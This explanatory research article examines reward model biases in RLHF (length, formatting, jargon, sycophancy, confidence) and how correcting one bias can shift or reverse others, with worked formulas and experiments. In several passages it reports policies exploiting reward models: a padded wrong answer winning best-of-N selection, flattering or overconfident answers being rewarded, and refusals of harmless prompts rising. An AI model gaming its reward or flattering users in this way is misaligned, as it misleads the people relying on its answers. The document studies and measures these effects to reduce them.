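# Interference between simultaneous debiasing objectives in reward model training

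## What are reward model biases, and what counts as interference between corrections?

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how good the answer is. Developers train it on judgements, by people or by other AI systems, about which of two answers is better. They then use its scores to train a second language model, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's answers. Training the policy this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can compare two replies and pick the better one.

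Reward models also learn unintended preferences from those judgements. They tend to give higher scores to answers that are long, neatly formatted, flattering or confident, whether or not these traits make the answers better. Researchers call these tendencies biases and have proposed dozens of corrections, each usually aimed at a single bias. But a reward model carries several biases in the same set of weights, so a correction for length might make it score overconfident answers higher or become worse at recognising a correct proof. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift from one bias to another.

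### Training on pairs of answers

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Labellers see a prompt with two or more answers, most often two, and say which they prefer. Each judgement becomes a triple of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The developers take an existing language model, make its final layer output one number instead of a next-word prediction, and train it to score chosen answers above rejected ones.

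The link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the preference loss, which is the average over all pairs of

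$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1, the formula gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.73, and the loss on that pair is 0.31. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results as 2 and 1.

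The loss falls whenever the scores predict the labels better, even if the improvement has nothing to do with quality. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was the chosen one in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. If the figure is 60%, a reward model that can detect only which answer is longer minimizes its loss by giving that answer a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points. This reduces the average loss only slightly, from 0.693 with no bonus to 0.673, but training can still find the improvement.

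But an imbalance in the labels can't be the whole explanation. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on a dataset in which the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707, including the prompt). Its scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on a separate benchmark.

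### From scores to behaviour

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong, using a reward model's scores for three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which calls the cat an illustration of quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong, got 4.47. Adding a few padding words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, so best-of-three selection would return the padded, incorrect answer.

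Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.18 gives the higher-scoring response a 54.5% chance of being preferred, which is close to a coin toss. Best-of-N selection still picks the response with the top score, however narrow the margin.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy itself. The standard objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

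Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy from before training, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) search for a good policy under this objective step by step, but the exact optimum has a simple form:

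$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the cat example, suppose the policy can give only the correct answer or the padded wrong one, and is equally likely to give either at the start. Lowering $\beta$ then amplifies the reward model's slight preference for the wrong answer. The policy gives that answer 54.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 86% with $\beta = 0.1$, and 97% with $\beta = 0.05$.

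Lamparth and colleagues stress that, under this formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. So a correction that stretches or shrinks the scores changes what the policy does, even if it leaves every ranking intact.

### The main biases

A spurious feature is a property of an answer that raises its score but, with everything else fixed, does not make the answer better. It is easiest to see in a pair of answers that differ in little else. The first five pairs in the table are adapted from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used a question about the health benefits of exercise. The last two follow templates from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026).

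| Feature | Answer without the feature | Answer with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Regular exercise strengthens the heart and muscles and lowers stress. | The same three benefits in a sentence several times as long, with asides on jogging, half-hour sessions and cortisol. |
| Formatting | Exercise brings a healthier heart, stronger bones and a better mood. | The benefits are: 1) healthier heart, 2) stronger bones, 3) better mood. |
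| Jargon | Exercise helps keep blood pressure and weight at healthy levels. | Exercise promotes haemodynamic homeostasis and adipocyte lipolysis. |
| Vagueness | Exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. | Exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. |
| Sycophancy | Research shows that exercise has several health benefits. | You are so right to ask, and your insightful question already points to the answer. |
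| Expressed confidence | I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42. | The answer is 42. |
| Answer position | The answer is D. Paris. | The answer is A. Paris. (Same question, options reordered.) |

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs by having a language model rewrite an ordinary answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. They did this for 100 questions per feature and asked three people to judge each pair. The models they tested chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. But for lists, reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, because people like lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. Reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did (about 50%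 of the time), whereas general-purpose language models acting as judges favoured them in roughly 75 to 85% of cases.

Fein and colleagues applied a stricter standard by testing five reward models on questions with known answers. A capable reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. But hedging a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a model got right without a user's suggestion, then added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then scored agreement with the user above the correct answer in 24 to 63% of cases. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of grade-school mathematics also varied with whether the correct option was A, B, C or D, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the steadiest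 models and 28 in the worst.

### Why length is only partly spurious

Length doesn't fit the definition of a spurious feature cleanly because it is partly informative. Padding adds nothing, but annotators are instructed to prefer more informative answers, which, as Li and colleagues point out, are usually longer. Length therefore sometimes reflects quality and sometimes only inflates the score. Some of the other features are also partly informative. A list is easier to read when the content is a list, confidence suits a correct answer, and agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right.

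As a hypothetical example, suppose each extra 100 words raises true quality by 0.3 points on average, because longer answers cover more ground, while a reward model that detects coverage only through length adds 0.5 points. Subtracting the excess 0.2 points leaves the scores about right. Subtracting all 0.5 removes all credit for coverage, and subtracting 0.8 makes the model favour short answers. The two larger corrections are overcorrections, meaning that they are so strong, or so badly aimed, that they lower true quality or reverse the original bias.

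A bias can reverse after developers try to correct it. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a correct and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and varied the length of the correct one. An older model picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy, which is the classic length bias. A newer model, whose developers had curated its training data against that bias, picked the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy.

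### Where corrections act

A debiasing objective is any penalty, constraint, data change or later edit meant to reduce a reward model's reliance on one named feature. These corrections are applied at four points.

Corrections to the training data change the pairs or their weights. Bharadwaj and colleagues add pairs in which the flattering or padded answer is the rejected one, while Wang and colleagues keep the existing pairs and reweight each by its estimated effect on benchmark losses. Corrections to the training loss penalise dependence on the feature or, as in the ODIN method that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes, split the reward into a quality part and a length part and discard the length part. Corrections to the model's internals, such as the one Fein and colleagues propose, find a direction in the network's activations that separates,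 for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtract the activations' component along it. Corrections to the finished score leave the reward model unchanged and subtract either a fixed penalty per unit of length or a fitted curve of score against length.

Correcting several biases in the training loss means adding several penalties to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda_1 P_1(\theta) + \lambda_2 P_2(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_K P_K(\theta).$$

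Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, the penalty $P_k$ is large when the model depends heavily on feature $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that penalty counts. Li and colleagues use two penalties, for length and for sycophancy, both with $\lambda_k = 1$. They train small classifiers alongside the reward model to predict, from its internal state, which answer in a pair is the longer one or the flattering one. The penalty grows as the classifiers become more accurate.

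Each penalty of this kind needs a measurable feature. Some features are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which covers five style features, measures length in characters and counts paragraphs by their line breaks. Sycophancy has no such direct measure. Because every term in the sum depends on the same $\theta$, lowering one penalty during training risks raising the other terms, and this risk grows when the features are correlated in the data.

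Choosing the weights is hard even for one feature. As a baseline, Li and colleagues tested a deduction of 0.001 times the answer's length. If length is measured in characters, the padded wrong answer in the cat example loses an extra 0.057 points because it is 57 characters longer than the correct one. This shrinks the gap from 0.18 to about 0.12, so the wrong answer still scores higher. Closing the gap takes a penalty roughly three times as large, which would deduct nearly 8 points more from a 3,000-character solution to a mathematics problem than from a 500-character one.

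### Three questions about interference

Interference is any harm that a correction does beyond its target. The literature often conflates three separate questions under headings like "trade-off" or "side effect".

An off-target effect occurs when correcting one bias changes another. For example, a length correction might raise the scores of overconfident answers. Off-target effects can also be welcome, since a length correction could just as well reduce the credit for flattery. Bias substitution, which gives the paper by Lamparth and colleagues its title, is the failure that occurs when optimisation shifts to another spurious feature and true quality does not improve.

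Correcting bias A may also change accuracy on some category of prompts, which is an off-target effect on competence. For example, a reward model might lose accuracy on safety prompts but gain it on ordinary chat, leaving its average accuracy almost unchanged. The drop on safety prompts is called a per-category regression.

Do corrections A and B together do something other than the sum of their separate effects? The difference is the interaction, and measuring it takes four reward models: one uncorrected, one with A, one with B and one with both. If $m$ is any measurement on a fixed collection of prompts and answers (the audit set), then

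$$\text{interaction} = (m_{AB} - m_0) - \big[(m_A - m_0) + (m_B - m_0)\big] = m_{AB} - m_A - m_B + m_0.$$

Suppose a reward model's safety accuracy is 85% with no correction, 84% after a length correction alone and 83% after a sycophancy correction alone. The corrections separately lower accuracy by 1 and 2 points, so if they don't interact, a model trained with both should score 82%. If it scores 78% instead, the interaction is −4 points. A score of 82% would still be a drop from 85%, but only from adding the two ordinary off-target effects.

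The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a length correction inflates confidence, a developer can add a correction for confidence. If it lowers safety accuracy, the length correction itself needs to be weaker or better targeted, and adding more corrections won't solve the problem. If the damage appears only when two corrections are applied together, testing each alone will not reveal it. Comparing a jointly corrected model with an uncorrected one shows whether the corrections helped overall, but not how they interact.

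### What the benchmarks average

Research on these corrections often uses three benchmarks, which average different things. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. It covers Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and subtly wrong replies), Safety (refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones) and Reasoning (code and mathematics), plus Prior Sets, a group of older preference datasets given half weight in the final average. Safety therefore makes up 22% of the score, and a nine-point fall there lowers the overall score by two points. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and presents every answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. Easy accuracy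 comes from the three in which the right answer has the richer style, Normal from the three with matching styles, and Hard from the three in which the wrong answer has the richer style. The overall score averages the four domains equally. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by asking for the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on the question) and ties. Ties instead uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and gives a reward model credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for separating right from wrong by more than it separates the right answers from each other. The final score averages the six domains equally, so a six-point loss in one lowers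 the total by one point.

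## Why would correcting one bias change another?

Length, confidence, flattery and quality are correlated in a language model's answers. A longer answer may hedge more, cover more material, or both. A reward for length therefore also changes how often the policy hedges and how much it covers, and a correction that removes this reward also removes those side effects.

Lamparth and colleagues measured one of these links. They analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posters who asked whether they had behaved badly, using only posts where other users had judged the poster at fault. Replies that sided with the poster anyway were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. Among these replies, a length penalty would therefore unintentionally favour the flattering ones. The link may depend on the format, since the models'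 separate yes-or-no verdicts showed no reliable association with length.

### A three-feature model

Lamparth and colleagues trace the consequences of such links in a model small enough to solve by hand. Three numbers describe each answer: $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. It helps to read them as length, expressed confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Only quality counts towards the true reward, which is $w f_3$, but the reward model's score is

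$$a f_1 + b f_2 + w f_3.$$

Before training, the length, confidence and quality of the policy's answers follow a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with quality ($\sigma$ no longer denotes the logistic function), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Length is still spurious in this model because, with quality held fixed, extra length adds nothing to the true reward.

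With a linear score and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, optimisation slides the whole distribution along without changing its shape. The new averages are

$$\bar f_1 = \frac{a + \rho b + \sigma w}{\beta}, \qquad \bar f_2 = \frac{\rho a + b}{\beta}, \qquad \bar f_3 = \frac{\sigma a + w}{\beta}.$$

Each feature moves because of its own coefficient and those of the features correlated with it. In the middle formula, $\rho a$ is the part of the policy's confidence that comes from the reward for length.

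Now suppose a correction removes the length term exactly. Setting $a$ to zero gives the changes:

$$\Delta \bar f_2 = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta(\text{true reward}) = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta}.$$

The first formula doesn't contain $b$, so the policy's confidence shifts by the same amount whether the reward model favors confident answers strongly, weakly or not at all.

For a worked case, take $a = b = w = 1$, $\beta = 4$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.3$.

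| Average under the optimal policy | Original score | Length term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Confidence | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Quality (also the true reward) | 0.325 | 0.250 |

Confident answers and good answers both tend to be long, so answers are still longer than before training even though nothing in the score rewards length. Although the correction removed only a spurious feature, quality falls by 0.075, almost a quarter, because the reward for length had been raising quality indirectly.

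Lamparth and colleagues classify this case as harmful bias substitution because they count any shift in another spurious feature, in either direction. That is a broad use of the term, since the policy here became less confident, which a developer would welcome. When $a$ is positive, removing the length term can raise confidence only if $\rho$ is negative. At $\rho = -0.5$, doing so doubles average confidence from 0.125 to 0.250, and quality falls by the same 0.075 as before. This is substitution in the ordinary sense, and it matches the direction of their language-model experiment, where a length penalty made a policy briefer and more confident. A negative correlation is plausible there because hedging adds words.

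In the linear model, correcting the length bias leaves the reward for confidence unchanged at $b$. When $\rho$ is negative, confidence still rises, because the reward for length had been holding it down and the correction removes that effect. This differs from the usual description of the failure, in which optimisation pressure blocked in one direction moves to another.

### Five outcomes

The two correlations determine what the correction does. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish five outcomes and split substitution by whether the true reward stays level or falls. The correlations below are their examples, and the changes come from the two formulas with $a = b = w = 1$ and $\beta = 4$.

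| Outcome | $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Success with redirection | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.125 | +0.075 |
| Substitution, neutral | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Substitution, harmful | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the length term raises true reward only when $\sigma$ is negative, meaning that the policy's longer answers tend to be worse. If longer answers tend to be better, removing the term lowers true reward. Removing only half of the term halves the loss, but no correction strength produces a gain.

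These correlations are properties of the policy's own answers, not of the reward model, so an audit set drawn from other models may have quite different ones. The same reward model with the same correction can therefore succeed with one policy and overcorrect with another. Lamparth and colleagues use this idea to prove that no score on a fixed audit set can distinguish the two outcomes.

Removing a term usually makes the scores vary less from answer to answer. In the worked case their variance falls from 4.6 to 2, so the corrected policy trains under a weaker reward, as if the developer had raised $\beta$. To separate this effect from that of removing the term, Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the correction that multiplies the remaining score by a constant to restore its original spread. Here the constant is $\sqrt{4.6/2}$, or about 1.52. With this rescaling, average quality is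 0.379, up from 0.325 for the uncorrected policy, and average confidence is 0.379, up from 0.375. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the same as before the correction. The result is therefore a success with slight redirection instead of a harmful substitution. The loss of quality in the worked case came from weaker training, and a lower $\beta$ would have more than reversed it.

### When do two corrections interact?

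Suppose the developer now wants to correct confidence as well. The simplest method is linear projection, which fits the score on all the features at once by least squares, then subtracts each unwanted feature times its fitted coefficient. In the three-feature model, the fit recovers $a$, $b$ and $w$ exactly. Subtracting $a f_1$ leaves the coefficient on confidence at $b$, so removing the two features together gives the same score as removing them one after the other, in either order. Lamparth and colleagues derive this from the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a standard result about regression.

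The effects on true reward are also additive. If confidence has a correlation of 0.2 with quality and the other numbers of the worked case stay the same, the true reward is 0.375 with no correction, 0.300 with length removed, 0.325 with confidence removed, and 0.250 with both removed. The separate losses of 0.075 and 0.050 sum to the joint loss of 0.125, so the interaction is zero.

This result requires a fixed linear score and jointly fitted coefficients. Developers often fit one feature at a time, for example when they subtract a curve of score against length. Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, and quality is uncorrelated with both features. The slope of the score on length alone is $a + \rho b = 1.5$. Length itself contributes only 1 of that, and the other 0.5 comes from confidence, which tends to be higher in long answers. The slope on confidence alone is also 1.5 for the same reason,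 so subtracting both slopes counts the overlap twice.

| How the developer fits the two corrections | Coefficient left on length | Coefficient left on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly | 0 | 0 |
| Each alone, then subtracts both | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Length first, then confidence on the corrected score | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Confidence first, then length on the corrected score | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The second row reverses both biases, so the corrected score penalises length and confidence. With a negative correlation, the correction is too small. At $\rho = -0.5$, each slope is only 0.5, so subtracting both leaves half of each bias. If the developer refits in sequence, the result depends on the order. If the developer keeps alternating between the two features, the leftover coefficients shrink to a quarter of their size with each full round, and the result eventually reaches the joint answer.

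Double-counting need not appear as an interaction. The covariance between score and length is 1.5 with no correction, 0 with the length penalty, 0.75 with the confidence penalty and −0.75 with both. The joint change is exactly the sum of the separate changes, so there is no interaction, but that sum is larger than the original bias. If the developer records only the size of the bias and ignores its sign, the four values are 1.5, 0, 0.75 and 0.75, and the interaction is +1.5. A signed measure is better here because it shows that the second penalty pushed the covariance below zero.

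Joint fitting also has a weakness, because developers can't include true quality in the regression. If they could measure it directly, they wouldn't need a reward model. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.3$, fitting the score on length and confidence alone gives coefficients of 1.4 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 1, because the length coefficient absorbs part of the effect of quality. Subtracting the fitted effects returns the optimal policy's average length and confidence to exactly their values before training, so by the usual measures both biases are gone. But its average quality is 0.22, compared with 0.25 if the developer had subtracted the true coefficients. Good answers in this model are somewhat longer than average, so a correction that prevents any increase in average length loses some of them.

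Retraining the reward model without length changes the weights on the remaining features. Suppose annotators do reward length and confidence, and a developer trains a new reward model that can't use length. The labels still reflect the preference for length, so the new model, fitted by least squares as a stand-in for preference training, uses confidence and quality to predict as much of that preference as it can. The weight on confidence rises from 1 to 1.5 and the weight on quality from 1 to 1.3. The policy's average confidence and quality are then 0.375 and 0.325, exactly the same as with the uncorrected reward model.

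Here the interaction is real and favourable. Forbidding length alone lowers the policy's average length from 0.45 to 0.285, while forbidding confidence alone leaves it at 0.45. Forbidding both lowers it to about 0.10, which is 0.19 lower than if the separate effects simply added up, because the model can no longer use confidence as a stand-in for length.

Rescaling rewards can by itself make two corrections interact. Many training pipelines divide rewards by their spread at each step, which has much the same effect as restoring the original spread after a correction. If the original spread is restored in the worked case, average quality is 0.325 with no correction, 0.379 with length removed, 0.432 with confidence removed and 0.536 with both removed. The gain from removing both is 0.05 larger than the sum of the separate gains, an interaction that is absent without rescaling.

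Real reward models aren't linear. Lamparth and colleagues add curvature to the score with a term $\gamma f_1^2$. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, the shifts in the worked case grow by a quarter, from −0.125 to −0.156 for confidence and from −0.075 to −0.094 for true reward. Curvature also makes the fitted coefficient depend on which answers the developer audits. In one of their examples, with $\gamma = 1$, the coefficient is 1.0 when the audited answers are of average length and −1.4 when they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter. A developer who used the shorter answers would add a bonus for length when trying to correct the length bias.

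The order of corrections can matter when one correction changes the score that the next one uses. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of combining different methods, such as a fitted curve for length and a reward model with separate outputs for content and style. They recommend that developers report the joint and sequential results side by side when the two differ.

### The precedent in image classification

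Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem earlier and called it shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue, such as water behind a seabird, that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that earlier methods assumed a single shortcut. When they tested models with several shortcuts present, suppressing one made the models rely more on another.

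UrbanCars, one of two benchmarks from Li, Evtimov and colleagues, controls the shortcuts precisely. The task is to classify a car by its body type, and every image is also labeled for its background and for an object beside the car. According to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, there are 4,000 training images of each body type and 500 images in each of the validation and test sets. Since the two body types are equally common, only the shortcuts are out of balance. The other benchmark, ImageNet-W, tests reliance on watermarks. Li, Evtimov and colleagues proposed a method called Last Layer Ensemble to handle several shortcuts at once.

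In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reran several methods on UrbanCars and found the same pattern in one of them, Just Train Twice. This method trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It closed the accuracy gap from misleading backgrounds, but the gap from misleading objects widened to 16.4 points.

Alavi also explains why, using a rule that is exact for a linear classifier. The rule assigns a strength to the real evidence and to each shortcut. The classifier gets an image right if the combined strength of the real evidence and the shortcuts that point to the right class exceeds that of the shortcuts that point to the wrong class. Correcting a shortcut sets its strength to zero, which helps on images where it was misleading but hurts on images where it was offsetting a different, misleading shortcut.

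The same addition works for a reward model comparing two answers. Suppose the correct answer is long and hedged and the wrong one is short and confident. Quality adds 1.0 to the correct answer's lead, length adds 0.8 and confidence subtracts 1.5, so the correct answer wins by 0.3. Without the length bias, it loses by 0.5. The confidence bias is unchanged, but the length bias no longer offsets part of it.

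In the linear model, Alavi proves that correcting more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. An experiment with photographs of birds showed both effects. The background matched the label in 95% of training images, and a watermark matched it in 90%. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% with neither correction to 93.4% with the background corrected, 85.8% with the watermark corrected, and 98.2% with both.

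The interaction formula gives −14.5 points for the last four figures. However, adding the separate gains of 26.9 and 19.3 points would have taken accuracy to 112.7%, which is impossible. A negative interaction near the top of a scale may mean only that there was no room left to improve.

The damage was larger when the real evidence was weak. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small images with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. When a correction removed a helpful shortcut while a misleading one remained, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. In a version with eight shortcuts, correcting four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. So learning to ignore some shortcuts did not teach the network to ignore shortcuts in general.

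Other work on several shortcuts at once is less conclusive. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a correction for transformer models, reports that performance with two shortcuts often falls between performance with either one alone. It suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves their interaction an open question.

### Penalties that suppress useful features

In the bird experiment, the developer knew which cues were spurious. Often nobody knows, so developers have to use a general penalty on the model's weights. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed linear models with three kinds of input: features known to matter, useful features that nobody has identified, and shortcuts mixed in with those unidentified features.

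An L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight, which favours models that use few features. If a shortcut perfectly copies a useful feature, the penalty is the same for both, and training may put all the weight on the shortcut. An L2 penalty grows with the square of each weight. Hong and colleagues conclude that it shrinks the weight on a shortcut, or at least never increases it, but also weakens useful features.

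The second half of that conclusion is right, but the guarantee is too strong. Suppose quality depends only on coverage, with a weight of 1, and length has a correlation of 0.9 with coverage but no effect of its own. Without a penalty, and with plenty of data, least squares finds the right weights, 1 for coverage and 0 for length. An L2 penalty of strength 0.5 changes them to 0.48 and 0.31, roughly halving the useful weight and creating a length bias. The paper's argument shows that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of features, which doesn't imply that every weight gets smaller.

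A penalty on one feature avoids changing others only to the extent that the measurement isolates that feature. For example, Li, Cheng and colleagues use a classifier-based length penalty. If longer answers usually cover more, information about coverage also helps the classifier predict length, so the penalty discourages the reward model from keeping that information.

### What carries over to reward models

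Correcting one bias can expose another that it used to offset. This mechanism applies directly to reward models because it requires only a score that adds up several features. The harm should appear in pairs of answers where the corrected bias used to favour the right answer and another bias favours the wrong one.

The guarantee about the worst group doesn't carry over so well. Alavi assumes that, within each class, the shortcuts are independent of one another and of the real evidence. Length and coverage in a written answer violate that assumption. Even in the cat-and-dog experiment, when the real evidence was weak, groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been corrected lost 8.5 points when they should not have changed. This happened because the remaining shortcuts had been helping the network correctly classify images it couldn't otherwise recognise.

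The source of a correlation also matters. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Seabirds live near water, for example, but a photographer's signature may appear on seabird pictures only because of who supplied them. Length bias probably has both sources, since thorough answers take more words and some annotators may also pick the longer answer out of haste. Rebalancing the data can remove the correlation that hasty annotators introduce, but the correlation between thoroughness and length will remain in whatever the policy writes.

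Training a policy on a reward model's scores also changes the answers that the reward model has to judge, whereas an image classifier's test images stay fixed. A small leftover preference in the reward model can therefore grow as training goes on. The image experiments don't measure this growth. They test whether the classifier picks the right label, while a policy also responds to how far apart the scores are.

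Finally, shortening an explanation without removing some of its content is harder than swapping the background of a photograph without touching the bird. Alavi tested the effect of bad edits by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the original label. When the correction covered only the background, a 5% share of bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. These edits made the bird seem unreliable as evidence, so the network relied on the watermark instead. When the correction covered both the background and the watermark, the network had no comparable shortcut to use, and accuracy was still 85.9% with a 10% share of bad edits.

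## What happens to the other biases when only one is corrected?

Answering this question requires measuring features that the correction did not target, and few such measurements exist. Among the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, they found only one that measured any untargeted feature of the policy besides length and benchmark accuracy. In that work, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that refusals of harmless prompts became 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common when their corrected reward model chose the answers.

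It also matters whether a shift appears in a reward model or in a policy. A reward model can have a bias that the policy trained on it never learns, and a correction that leaves the reward model unchanged can still give the policy a new tendency.

### A length penalty in policy training

The most direct test so far is on a policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues studied it. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward model stayed frozen. The correction was a deduction from its score:

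$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the answer. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8 and used four random seeds for each value, which made twelve runs of 600 steps on chat prompts. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting an answer from 204 to 170 tokens gains 2.7 points.

They then tested each policy on other tasks. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the policy gave each answer with a probability that it was right. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and actual accuracy, with answers sorted into ten confidence bands. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the probabilities don't distinguish between the two. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To measure sycophancy, the researchers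 counted how often the policy dropped a correct answer, or changed any answer, when a user pushed back. The table shows averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
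| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers dropped | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |
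| All answers changed | 0.72 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy changed significantly. But at $\lambda = 8$, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, stated confidence rose by 4 points, and confidence predicted correctness less well. Training without the penalty left confidence, calibration and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

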